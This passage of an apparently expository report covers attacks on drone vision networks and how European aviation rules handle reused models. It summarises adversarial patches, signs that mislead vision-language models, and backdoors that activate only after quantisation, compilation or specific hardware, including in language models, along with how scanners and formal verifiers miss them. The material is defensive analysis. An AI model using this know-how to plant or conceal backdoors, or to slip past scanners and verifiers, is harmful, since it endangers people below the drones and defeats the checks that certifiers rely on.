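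But this protection may not last. Anyone can buy a commercial drone and try to extract its network, which Xie and colleagues consider feasible. Some attacks don't need the weights. *Banshee* (2026) describes using sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera. This made the built-in tracker of a closed-source industrial drone switch to the wrong target in 60% of in-flight trials. In the sign tests, GPT-4o, whose weights are secret, was easier to mislead than the public model, which Burbano and colleagues think is because it reads text better.

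A drone maker loses little by keeping its fine-tuned weights private. It should still test the network as if the attacker had them, especially since nobody can recall a backbone that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### What the defences achieve and cost

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, in the hope that its outputs will change less abruptly. Lei and colleagues instead combine three backbones and give more weight to whichever is most confident. Two are public backbones with adversarial training, and the third is trained only on the customer's own clean images.

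| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of DroNet (Marcello) | Success rate fell from 98.5% to 92.2% | Training took 16.5 hours instead of 4.1 |
| Distillation of DroNet, best setting (Marcello) | Success rate fell from 99.9% to 61.2% | Training took 8.5 hours instead of 4.1 |
| Gen-AF, an earlier way to fine-tune securely (Lei and colleagues) | Accuracy under attack rose from 35.6% to 62.3% | Accuracy on clean images fell from 82.0% to 68.7% |
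| Three backbones, traffic signs (Lei and colleagues) | Accuracy under attack rose from 14.2% to 70.1% | The drone must run three networks |

The extra training time is acceptable, but the loss of accuracy may be too large. With Gen-AF, errors on 1,000 clean images would rise from 180 to 313. A delivery drone makes many ordinary landings and may never meet an attacker, so a defence like this could cause more accidents than it prevents.

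Combining backbones avoids that loss, and the variety of backbones itself seems to help. In one test, combining three backbones without adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%. But the attacker in these experiments did not design the images to mislead all three at once, and a small onboard computer may not be able to run three networks.

Another approach is to clean up the image before the model processes it. According to the 2026 survey of drone security, software that treats a suspected patch as an obstruction and removes it cuts attack success by about 30%. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for some classifiers, but Xie and colleagues knew of none for trackers.

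Checks over time look for behaviour that real objects don't show, such as a tracking box that suddenly changes shape. Xie and colleagues tested three of them. PercepGuard detected 60.7% of the basic umbrella attacks and raised false alarms in 0.7% of ordinary tracking. After the team redesigned the patterns to keep the box shaped like a person, PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of attacks. VOGUES detected 52.4% of the redesigned attacks, but it also raised false alarms for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. The third check missed the attack at every setting they tried, including settings that caused false alarms in normal flight. A check that works against existing patterns may therefore fail once attackers know about it.

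The simplest defence against misleading signs is to make the model ignore all text, but it would then also ignore genuine warnings. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model should judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a system that does this. In a copy of the rooftop test, the system detected people on the roof that the sign labelled safe and chose another site. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

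A second kind of sensor can expose some of the camera network's errors, and a runtime monitor could then reject the landing spot. Lidar would show that a parked car stands well above the ground, whatever pattern lies beside it. But it would help little if the attacker wanted an empty road to pass for a walkway, because both are flat. Few studies seem to have measured how much a second sensor helps a drone under attack, and every added sensor brings weight, cost and faults of its own, such as the false lidar readings in Amazon's 2024 crashes.

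## When the model that flies differs from the model that was tested

Researchers ran almost all the tests described so far on networks as they came out of training. A drone usually runs a converted version, which stores its numbers less precisely and does its sums in a different order. The two versions nearly always give the same output on ordinary images, but a test result or proof for one may not hold for the other.

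### Why makers convert a network

Training normally produces weights stored as 32-bit numbers. The landing network's Swin-L backbone has about 200 million weights, which take up about 800 megabytes. Quantisation to 8-bit whole numbers cuts this to about 200 megabytes. The small computer modules in drones and vehicles typically have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, 2026), which the network shares with other programs. Quantisation also saves time and battery power, because arithmetic on whole numbers is three to five times faster (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, *Qu-ANTI-zation*, 2021).

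A compiler then translates the network into instructions for a particular chip. To save time, it merges and reorders operations. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example in which the compiler replaces

(0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1x + 0.2

The original and compiled networks are mathematically equivalent, but a computer rounds after each step, so their results can differ in the last digits. With three widely used compilers, the outputs differed by no more than about a millionth, and the labels on all 100 sample images stayed the same. This is why engineers usually treat compilation as harmless.

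### How rounding can change a decision

Quantisation replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

rounded weight = s × round(w / s)

Suppose a tiny network decides whether a grey patch is safe to land on. It multiplies three features by the weights 0.26, 0.36 and −0.64, adds the results and answers "safe" if the total is above zero. If all three features equal 1, the total is −0.02 and the answer is "unsafe". Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.3, 0.4 and −0.6, which raises the total to 0.1 and changes the answer to "safe". Each weight rose by only 0.04, but the three increases added up, and the original total was close to zero. If the third feature were 2, the totals would be −0.66 and −0.5, and both versions would answer "unsafe".

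More bits allow a smaller step, about 0.008 with 8 bits and 0.14 with 4 bits for weights between −1 and 1. Hong and colleagues found that 8-bit quantisation hardly changed the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers. With 4 bits, the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, fell from 92.6% to 66.8% on ten classes of everyday images. A maker would notice such a drop in any accuracy test.

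An attacker can exploit the information that rounding discards. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so many full-precision networks become the same quantised network. Dardini and colleagues prove that these networks need not behave alike. In the example, the original weights give the right answer but round to a network that gives the wrong one, and an attacker can search for such weights.

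### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Hong and colleagues did this with image classifiers. They assumed an attacker who trains and publishes the model and knows the victim's data, but has no control over how the victim quantises the model. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. The table gives the attack success rate at each precision.

| Network and task | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
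|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 10 classes | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18, 10 classes | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2, 10 classes | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG16, 200 classes | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| ResNet18, 200 classes | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| MobileNetV2, 200 classes | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

With ten classes, the trigger would succeed about 10% of the time by chance, so in four of the six cases it did almost nothing before quantisation. The other two backdoors were already partly active at full precision, where a scanner might find them, and one of these failed at 8 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack on another network, AlexNet, and again found a success rate above 90% at 8 bits.

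Another of Hong and colleagues' attacks needs no trigger. A tampered ResNet18 recognised 98.9% of the images in one chosen class at full precision but none of them at 8 bits, while its accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 92%. A landing network altered this way might recognise vehicles at full precision and stop recognising them after conversion to 8 bits.

Fine-tuning the whole network on a small set of clean images removed the backdoor. Retraining only the last layer for a new task did not fully remove it, and the resulting network put 70% of images containing the trigger into a single class, though not the one the attacker had chosen. The landing drone's maker fine-tunes all the weights before quantising them, which should help. But the attacker in these experiments had not planned for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning does not protect against an insider who alters the network afterwards.

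Dardini and colleagues built similar backdoors into two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. In tests, neither model confused friend and enemy before quantisation, but afterwards one swapped them in up to 85% of cases. The messages were artificial, and whether the backdoor survived a different quantisation method depended on the method and the model.

The quantisation tool can also introduce the backdoor. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, started with a clean model and tampered with the code that decides whether each weight rounds up or down. In the example above, such code could turn 0.26 into 0.2 instead of 0.3. Many such small changes planted a backdoor in VGG16 that worked 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by only 0.8%. The attacker has to control the tool or the conversion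 service, but not the training. An early experiment suggested that 8-bit models are harder to attack than 4-bit ones, because with smaller steps, rounding changes each weight less. The malicious Ultralytics releases ran on machines where engineers may also convert YOLO models, so a different payload could have tampered with the rounding.

A maker could scan the model after conversion, but scanners may work less well then. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five scanners on classifiers with an ordinary backdoor that works at any precision. The overall detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to zero at 8 bits, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The study was small and covered one kind of backdoor, but it suggests that scanning could miss a dormant backdoor both before conversion, when there is little to find, and afterward, when scanners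 work less well.

### Compilers that insert or activate a backdoor

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker controls the compiler. The researchers modified TVM, a popular open-source compiler, to add a hidden check for a trigger to the models it compiled. The backdoor worked every time and never changed an answer on clean inputs. Inspecting the training data or the weights can't reveal it, because it is in neither. Retraining doesn't help either, since the compiler can add the check again. In one compiled language model, the check added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, and an analyst would probably find them only by knowing what to look for.

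The image trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel patch with tiny brightness changes in a secret pattern. Noise or image compression could destroy it, so an attacker could hardly paint it on the ground for a drone's camera to see. But a malicious compiler could check for a coarser trigger.

A genuine compiler can activate a backdoor too. In Chen and colleagues' main compiler experiments, the attacker publishes a model designed for the compiler the victim will use. The model magnifies the tiny numerical differences caused by compilation until they switch the backdoor on. The team tested six image classifiers with PyTorch's own compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor. Four scanners found nothing unusual in the models before compilation. The trigger had no effect at that stage, but it worked 96.6% to 100% of the time after compilation. Some backdoors still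 worked when the victim used a compiler other than the one the attacker had prepared for. The attack also succeeded on a small network with TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler.

One version of this backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with one combination of compiler and processor, and no better than chance with the other five. A maker who compiled that model for a workstation and tested it there could miss the backdoor even if the test included the right trigger.

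The team also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, all presumed free of tampering, and found patterns in 31 of them that could change a label after compilation. They searched using images constructed to give two labels nearly equal scores, so the figure doesn't show how often such errors would occur in flight.

The same model can give different results on different chips. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, report that a sum that should equal 1 came to 0.99999994 on one Nvidia processor and 0.99999905 on another. They planted backdoors in three kinds of image classifier so that a chosen image received different labels on different processors, usually succeeding in more than 90% of attempts. This is a weaker threat to a drone, because the attacker has to choose the exact image in advance and a moving camera is unlikely to reproduce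 it. The experiments also used data-centre and workstation processors. A single step of fine-tuning removed at least about 94% of the backdoors.

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version found in seven language models. A trigger word worked only when the user switched on standard speed optimisations. Its average success rate ranged from 62% to 95%, depending on the optimisation. The best of the three defences in the paper cut the rate to 2% or less.

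### When a proof covers a different calculation

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove, for example, that no small change to an image alters a network's answer. The usual proofs concern a network that calculates with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, enough to store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. Working from left to right in 32 bits, a computer therefore gets

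16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

because the first addition rounds back to 16,777,216. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, as it is on paper. The order matters as well, since doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives the correct answer even in 32 bits.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like this into a classifier of handwritten digits and used the result to switch malicious behaviour on or off. One network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten configurations of well-known verifiers that the team tried missed this kind of backdoor. A verifier can be correct about a network computed with real numbers and still certify a model that misbehaves once deployed. All ten also missed a backdoor that depended on a rare order of additions, though it never became active in the environments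 the team tested.

The number of images processed at once can change the order of additions. In one test on a graphics processor, another backdoored network was 98.11% accurate on batches of ten images but only 0.11% accurate on single images. All the verifiers detected this backdoor, but an accuracy test run in batches would have missed it. Engineers often test in batches to save time, whereas a landing drone has to process each camera frame as it arrives.

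These were planted backdoors. In a network without one, a difference of a millionth matters only when two labels nearly tie, but a proof is supposed to cover those inputs too. Rounding can also make ordinary functions lose properties that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used inside some networks. As its input grows, SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

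Szász and colleagues think a verifier would need to follow the device's exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations, which is practical only if the device always calculates in the same order. They do not offer such a verifier. Whole-number arithmetic may be easier to verify, because the order of additions makes no difference as long as the totals stay in range. A fully quantised landing network could therefore be easier to verify than the original, provided the proof covers the quantised version.

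### What a drone maker can check

The most useful step is to repeat the accuracy tests on the drone's own computer, one image at a time, with the exact model file the drone will fly with. This would expose a network that lost too much accuracy in quantisation or stopped recognising vehicles, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test images.

Comparing a model's outputs before and after conversion can reveal accidental faults, such as a wrongly converted layer, even on unlabeled images. But this check can miss backdoors. Chen and colleagues' backdoored models gave the same label before and after compilation on at least 99.9% of clean images, much as untampered models did. The check would also miss a backdoor that is active in both versions.

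The maker also has to decide which differences between the two versions are acceptable. If the landing network labels a million pixels and the two versions agree on 99.99% of them, 100 pixels differ. These are probably harmless if they are scattered along the edges of lawns. But at 5 centimetres per pixel, a person seen from above covers only about 100 pixels, so the differing pixels could be a whole person. The maker should compare the versions on each class and on the chosen landing spot, as well as on overall agreement.

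Pinning the versions of the conversion tools prevents an update from silently changing the result. It doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious, or if the attacker designed the model for that version. Many makers follow a supplier's published instructions, so an attacker may be able to guess which version they use. Switching to another compiler or quantisation method can disable a dormant backdoor, but not reliably. In Hong and colleagues' tests, one alternative method cut the backdoor's success rate to about 25% at 8 bits, while two others left it at about 99%.

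With a reproducible build, two separate machines convert the same model and should produce identical files. If the files differ, someone may have tampered with the tools on one machine. The publisher's signature can't reveal this because it covers only the file before conversion. Comparing the files won't detect an attack if both machines use the same malicious compiler, or if the model is designed to exploit a compiler that hasn't been tampered with. Files can also differ without tampering, because some compilers choose between methods by timing them.

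Pinning and rebuilding both require access to the tools, so a developer who uses DJI's conversion platform can do neither and has to rely on testing the result. Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify. This advice is sensible, but following it could rule out the chip maker's own compiler, which may be the fastest one available.

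Fine-tuning before conversion also helps against a malicious publisher. It cut the success rate of the compiler-activated backdoor from nearly 100% to 24%, 18% and 5% on three networks, though all three rates were still above chance. Fine-tuning cannot remove anything a conversion tool adds later. The maker has to repeat the onboard tests after each round of fine-tuning and whenever the compiler or the chip changes.

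## What Europe's aviation regulator asks of a reused model

The maker of the delivery drone can test the converted network on the aircraft and repeat the tests after every change, but someone outside the company may also have to accept the results. In Europe this is often EASA. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024, includes a few pages on models that a maker did not train from scratch. They cover open-source models, off-the-shelf models and fine-tuning, so they apply almost directly to the drone's downloaded backbone.

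The concept paper is not law, and meeting its objectives does not guarantee approval. But EASA can write the objectives into the terms of an individual certification project. It is also using Issue 02 of the paper as the basis for binding rules, according to its rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

Issue 02 covers two levels of AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, while Level 2 systems can act on their own under a person's oversight. A drone that picks its landing spot while a remote pilot watches and can overrule it would probably be Level 2. If nobody is watching, it is closer to Level 3, advanced automation, which Issue 02 doesn't cover. Many delivery companies presumably want to reach Level 3, since paying a pilot to watch each landing is expensive.

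### What learning assurance consists of

EASA breaks learning assurance, the evidence from data and training that a network behaves as required, down into objectives. It labels most of them by stage of work:

- DA objectives cover the requirements, including the operational design domain;
- DM objectives cover collecting, labelling, preparing and checking the data;
- LM objectives cover training the model and testing the result;
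- IMP objectives cover converting the model and testing it on the aircraft's hardware.

The number of objectives that apply depends on how much harm a failure could do.

Some of this evidence is numerical. EASA wants a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network may perform on new images than on the ones used to measure it. Suppose the maker tests the finished landing system on 10,000 independently chosen scenes, and the network proposes unsafe ground in 100 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives, with 95% confidence,

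true error rate ≤ 1% + √(ln 20 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 2.2%

The maker would use 2.2% rather than 1% to estimate how often the network fails. It would then work out how many of these failures the ordinary landing code catches, for example by rejecting a spot that is too small for the drone. If the remaining risk is too high, the maker has to retrain the network, add another safeguard or exclude the conditions in which the errors cluster.

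The calculation assumes that new scenes come at random from the same conditions as the test scenes, so it does not cover scenes an attacker has arranged.

### Daedalean's advantage

EASA developed much of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera systems for aircraft. They published joint reports in 2020 and 2021, one on a network that helps a pilot find and approach a runway and the other on a network that spots nearby aircraft. Issue 02 includes the runway system as a worked example.

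Daedalean collected flight recordings for its own systems, so it could document where an image came from, who labelled it and whether it went into the training or test set. The landing drone's maker can do this for its aerial photographs, but not for Cityscapes or ImageNet, which other people assembled years ago for research. Learning assurance grew out of a case in which the company controlled its data, so it is harder to apply to a downloaded backbone.

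Approval takes time even with controlled data. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, which does not name the system's maker. It is unclear whether that happened. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) still described AI that assists aircrew as being explored and mentioned no certified system. This may indicate a delay, but a general overview might omit a single approval.

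The uses of computer vision that EASA expects include one like the landing drone's. In the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA representative Waller lists detecting obstacles on a delivery pad.

### Checking whether a downloaded model fits the job

Under objective RU-01, the maker must assess the implications of reusing a model before building it into anything. This means comparing the model's original purpose, operational design domain and performance with what the new use needs. The maker also checks whether the technical documentation is adequate, whether a licence or law restricts use of the model, and how rigorous the development has to be.

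The landing drone's starting weights were trained for the same task the drone performs, labelling every pixel, but under very different conditions. The Cityscapes photographs show streets in daylight and mostly good weather, in about 50 cities, nearly all German. The drone views the ground from above and may fly at dusk or over snow. The performance figures that come with the weights are therefore a poor guide to how well the model will work on the drone.

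The licences for a reused model and its training data are easy to overlook. The Cityscapes dataset is licensed for non-commercial use only, and lawyers disagree about whether this restriction also applies to weights trained on the images. Ultralytics offers its YOLO models under either an open-source licence that can oblige users to publish their own code or a paid commercial licence. A delivery company could therefore have no clear legal right to use a technically suitable network in its drones.

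None of the points in RU-01 concerns tampering, so the maker in the earlier example could complete the assessment of the university laboratory's backdoored backbone without finding anything wrong.

For RU-02, the maker analyses what the model does and confirms that it matches the requirements and the design of the surrounding system. This can catch serious mistakes, such as the lack of a class for people in Banerjee and Faieghi's benchmark. Comparing the list of hazards with the list of classes would show the omission before the drone flew, and fine-tuning with a new class might then fix it.

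RU-03, the third reuse objective, requires the maker to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. This is hard to apply to a neural network.

### Off-the-shelf models and fine-tuned ones

EASA asks for more or less further evidence depending on what the maker does with the downloaded model. It divides off-the-shelf models into two categories. A category 1 model still has to be converted for the aircraft's computer, as most weights from Hugging Face do. A category 2 model is ready to run and has already been verified on the intended hardware. EASA treats fine-tuning separately, under transfer learning.

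| Evidence | Category 1: needs conversion | Category 2: ready to run | Fine-tuned by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional analysis and unused functions (RU-02, RU-03) | Required | Required | Required for the original model |
| Data management (DM) | For the test data only | For the test data only | For the data sets the maker uses |
| How training was done (LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11) | Supplier's documentation may be enough | Supplier's documentation may be enough | Required |
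| Tests of the trained model (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15) | Required | Not required | Required |
| Conversion (IMP-01 to IMP-05) | Required | Not required | Required |
| Tests of the converted model (IMP-06 to IMP-11) | Required | Required | Required |

If the supplier of an off-the-shelf model has documented how it trained the network, how reproducible the training was and how it derived a generalisation bound, the maker can use that evidence instead of producing it again. Where the documentation falls short, the learning objectives apply in full. This will usually be the case with a public backbone, because a typical download page gives only the architecture, the name of the data set and an accuracy score. The maker would then have to supply the missing evidence about training it did not do, and for some of it the only practical way may be to train the network again.

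The lighter treatment of category 2 is reasonable if the supplier is a specialist firm that tested the model for this purpose. But a malicious compiler could have hidden a backdoor in a ready-to-run model. The remaining tests on the aircraft's hardware would find ordinary faults but probably not a dormant backdoor.

The landing drone's maker fine-tunes its network, so LM-01 to LM-15 all apply. EASA gives credit for the supplier's documentation only towards explainability, the evidence that helps engineers and investigators understand the model's behaviour. As written, the requirements are stricter for an adapted model than for one used unchanged.

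The effect of the objectives depends on which training they cover. If they cover only the maker's own fine-tuning, the maker can meet them with its logs and tests, and the backbone's earlier training goes largely unexamined. If they cover everything that shaped the weights, almost no public backbone would qualify. The narrower reading fits EASA's wording better, because the agency tells the maker to carry out the data and learning processes for the new task. EASA also asks for special attention to the original model's documentation, version and quality, but it doesn't explain how much attention is enough when the original trainer kept few records.

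Once EASA has approved a network, the work that must be repeated after a change depends on what changed. If the company wants to fly in another city with different roofs and pavements, it needs new data for those conditions and has to repeat most of the learning objectives. A new version of the training software doesn't affect the data, but the learning and conversion objectives must be met again. A new onboard computer requires repeating the conversion objectives, but not those on training. This is sensible because compilers and chips can change a network's results, and it gives the maker a financial reason to avoid casual updates.

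### Whether a maker can switch off what it doesn't use

Engineers can find the code for an unwanted function in ordinary avionics software and show that nothing calls it, but to do the same for a general-purpose backbone, they would first have to decide what counts as a function.

OneFormer, the network in Banerjee and Faieghi's system, is a good test case because a user can name its functions. Its designers trained one set of weights to label each pixel by class, to outline individual objects, and to do both together. A short text input selects the task. The landing drone needs only the pixel labels, so the maker can fix this input in the code and ensure that nothing else on board can change it. The maker can also discard output classes the drone never uses, such as traffic lights. An engineer can review both measures. They are probably close to what EASA meant, since its example is a complex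 model used for only a few of the things it can do.

However, all the tasks share the same weights, and fixing the input removes none of those weights. In the toy landing-pad network described earlier, deleting every output except "safe pad" would leave the chessboard's weight at −9. A backdoor that mislabels a road uses the function the maker wants to keep.

The maker could go further and prune the network, removing parts that stay inactive on its aerial images. Removing such a part doesn't change the network's answers on those images, and it might disable the response to a trigger. But the same part might be needed to recognise something too rare to appear in the images, such as an overturned pram. Pruning can also damage ordinary performance, as CLP did when it stopped the BadBone attack.

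To analyse the unused functions, the maker needs a complete list of them, but the publisher can list only those it knows about and is willing to disclose. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof implies that, for at least some networks, no efficient inspection can show that such a list is complete.

A maker can therefore meet RU-03 for a general backbone's inputs and outputs, but not for everything its weights might do. EASA does not specify which of these it requires. If it required the second, it would in effect ban general backbones, which would be odd in a text on how to reuse them. If it accepts the first, it should not treat compliance with RU-03 as evidence that a model has no backdoors. An applicant would do better to state this limit and rely on another safeguard for whatever else the weights might do.

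### The security objectives

EASA addresses deliberate attacks in three separate objectives. Under IS-01, the maker identifies security risks that could affect safety, including those specific to machine learning. Under IS-02, it documents how it will reduce them. Under IS-03, it shows that the protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

For IS-01, EASA names three kinds of attack: evasion (its term for adversarial examples), poisoning, and oracle attacks. In an oracle attack, somebody sends the model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, perhaps to copy the model or to prepare an evasion attack. EASA also points makers to a 2021 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. That report lists a compromised software library as a threat, which fits the Ultralytics break-in quite well.

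An oracle attack matters less when the backbone is public, because the attacker already has most of the weights and, as Arakelyan and colleagues found, may not need to query the finished network. A maker that copied EASA's three attacks into its risk assessment without considering reuse could put effort into protecting a backbone that anyone can download.

EASA acknowledges that there are "no commonly recognised protection measures" that work in every case, and warns that the protection of a machine-learning system may lose its effectiveness faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants such systems to fail safely when they meet an unforeseen attack. For the landing drone, this could mean climbing away and asking the remote pilot for help, which is a sound response as long as an onboard system can detect that something is wrong.

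IS-03 is the most difficult of the three. Without knowing the trigger, the maker can't measure how much a protection lowers the attack success rate. EASA suggests using STRIP, the image-blending method, to check for poisoning before the model enters service. But STRIP works poorly with pixel labels and invisible triggers, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the model isn't poisoned.

A more informative test would be for the maker to plant several backdoors in a copy of the network, triggered by painted symbols of different sizes, and see how many its scanners and onboard checks catch. Catching 19 out of 20 would be evidence that they can detect backdoors of those kinds, but not that they can detect one an attacker designed to evade the scanners.

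Separate European rules, one of which has applied since October 2025, require approved aviation organisations to manage information security in their design and production work. These rules could help protect the training computers that the Ultralytics code might have reached, but they don't bind the volunteer or university laboratory that published the backbone.

### The landing drone measured against the objectives

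Suppose the maker downloads the backbone, fine-tunes it on its own aerial images, follows the best advice from the earlier cases, and then prepares its evidence for EASA.

| Objective | What EASA asks for | What the maker has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU-01 | Assessment of the effects of reuse | Research paper, scores on street scenes, licence text | Documentation to aviation standards, perhaps a clear right to commercial use |
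| RU-02 | Proof that the functions fit the requirements | List of hazards and classes, results for each class | Little, once the network has a class for people |
| RU-03 | Analysis and deactivation of unused functions | Fixed task input, unused classes discarded | Any way to show what else the shared weights can do |
| DM-01 to DM-07 | Controlled and checked data | Records for its own aerial images | Comparable records for Cityscapes and ImageNet |
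| LM-01 to LM-15 | Evidence about training and the trained model | Fine-tuning logs, test results, an error bound | Logs and checks from the original training |
| IMP-01 to IMP-11 | Evidence about conversion and the converted model | Tests on the drone's own computer, one image at a time | Insight into any closed conversion tool |
| CM-01, QA-01 | Version control and quality assurance | Exact version and checksum of the download | What happened to the file before publication |
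| IS-01 | List of security risks | Known attacks on packages, data, weights and images | Knowledge of everyone who handled the model |
| IS-02 | Plan to reduce the risks | Pinned software, safer file formats, scans, a second sensor | A defence that works against an unknown trigger |
| IS-03 | Proof that the protections work | Results against attacks the maker staged | Results against a real attacker's method |

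Most of the gaps concern events before the maker downloaded the model. The maker can narrow some of them, for instance by testing the network on more kinds of scene, but testing cannot recover a training log that nobody kept. The maker could avoid the problem by training its own backbone, but that would be expensive and might produce a less accurate network, which would not obviously be safer even with better records.

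Ten rows of partial evidence also don't establish a conclusion on their own. An assurance case is a structured argument meant to reach one. It starts from a claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a widely used method for building assurance cases for machine learning. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

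For the landing drone, the main claim might be that the vision system sends the aircraft onto a person or into traffic less often than an agreed rate. One smaller claim would be that the training data suited the task. The maker can support that claim for its own aerial photographs, but for the inherited training it has to write down an assumption, such as "the original training introduced no dangerous behaviour". A reviewer can then ask what happens if the assumption is false. If the drone would land on a road, the maker needs to add a separate check that can block the landing. The argument would then depend more on that check, which the maker can build and test itself, and less on how the weights were originally trained.

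An assurance case can be wrong, and a maker under pressure may write a persuasive one for a weak system. But it lets the reviewer see the assumption about the backbone instead of having to discover it.

### Which drones EASA examines

Many drones will never go through this process. The European drone rules of 2019 divide flights into three categories. In the open category, light drones fly low and within the pilot's sight, without prior approval. Pilots may not drop anything, so parcel delivery rarely qualifies. In the specific category, the operator usually carries out a risk assessment and applies to the national aviation authority for permission. The certified category covers the highest-risk flights, such as carrying passengers or flying large drones over crowds, and EASA certifies the design much as it would a crewed aircraft.

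A delivery drone normally falls in the specific category. The risk assessment gives its operation a level from I to VI, depending mainly on the people below and the air traffic around it. The drone needs a certificate from EASA at levels V and VI, and EASA verifies the design at level IV. At the lower levels, the authority can generally accept declarations from the operator or the maker.

The same landing network could therefore receive very different scrutiny in two aircraft. On a heavy drone flying over a city centre, EASA engineers might check each reuse objective. On a small drone with a parachute, flying over a thinly populated suburb, the backbone might never be examined. Concentrating on the most dangerous flights makes sense for preventing accidents but less sense for preventing attacks, because one printed pattern might affect a thousand small drones that each looked low-risk.

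### Rules in preparation

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. They contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They don't yet say how each branch of aviation should apply them. A second proposal, announced for 2026, is meant to do that, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. By September 10, EASA had published neither its replies nor the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

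In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until August 12. The draft adds guidance on Level 3 systems, which include aircraft that operate with no person present, and on further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The landing drone's maker now has draft guidance for a drone that lands with nobody watching.

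The draft may also be less strict about reused models. According to mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous blog post, the draft cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, as long as a failure would not be too serious and the maker evaluates their performance carefully. The post covers only the draft's opening chapters, so it doesn't show whether EASA has changed RU-01, RU-02 or RU-03. Until a final Issue 03 appears, Issue 02 remains the safer text to plan around.

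The industry is also writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to give makers an agreed way to develop machine-learning systems for aircraft, with or without a crew. According to slides from an August 2025 meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition was then limited to networks that, like the landing network, learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they fly.

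The draft standard also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades development from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, and the draft covers nothing above level C. If a safety analysis put the landing network at A or B because its failure could kill someone on the ground, the maker could not use the standard for it. The maker might lower the level by adding an independent check that catches bad landings.

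Information security was also outside the scope, so a maker could follow every step without considering backdoors. A separate report on security is in preparation. Both documents are still drafts, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists December 31, 2026 as the target for both. The schedule slipped from June 2026 after an early vote produced about 1,800 comments.

EASA can set special conditions for a single project when no finished rule exists. It drafted one such condition, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, after applicants proposed to put a trained neural network on board an aircraft. Special conditions let a company proceed before the rules are ready, but the next company can't be sure the same evidence will be enough.

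### Poisoned components in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals with poisoned pretrained models more directly than EASA's reuse objectives do. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers have to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, attacks on the training data, and attacks on "pre-trained components used in training". Tampering with a backbone is an attack of this last kind, which the article calls model poisoning.

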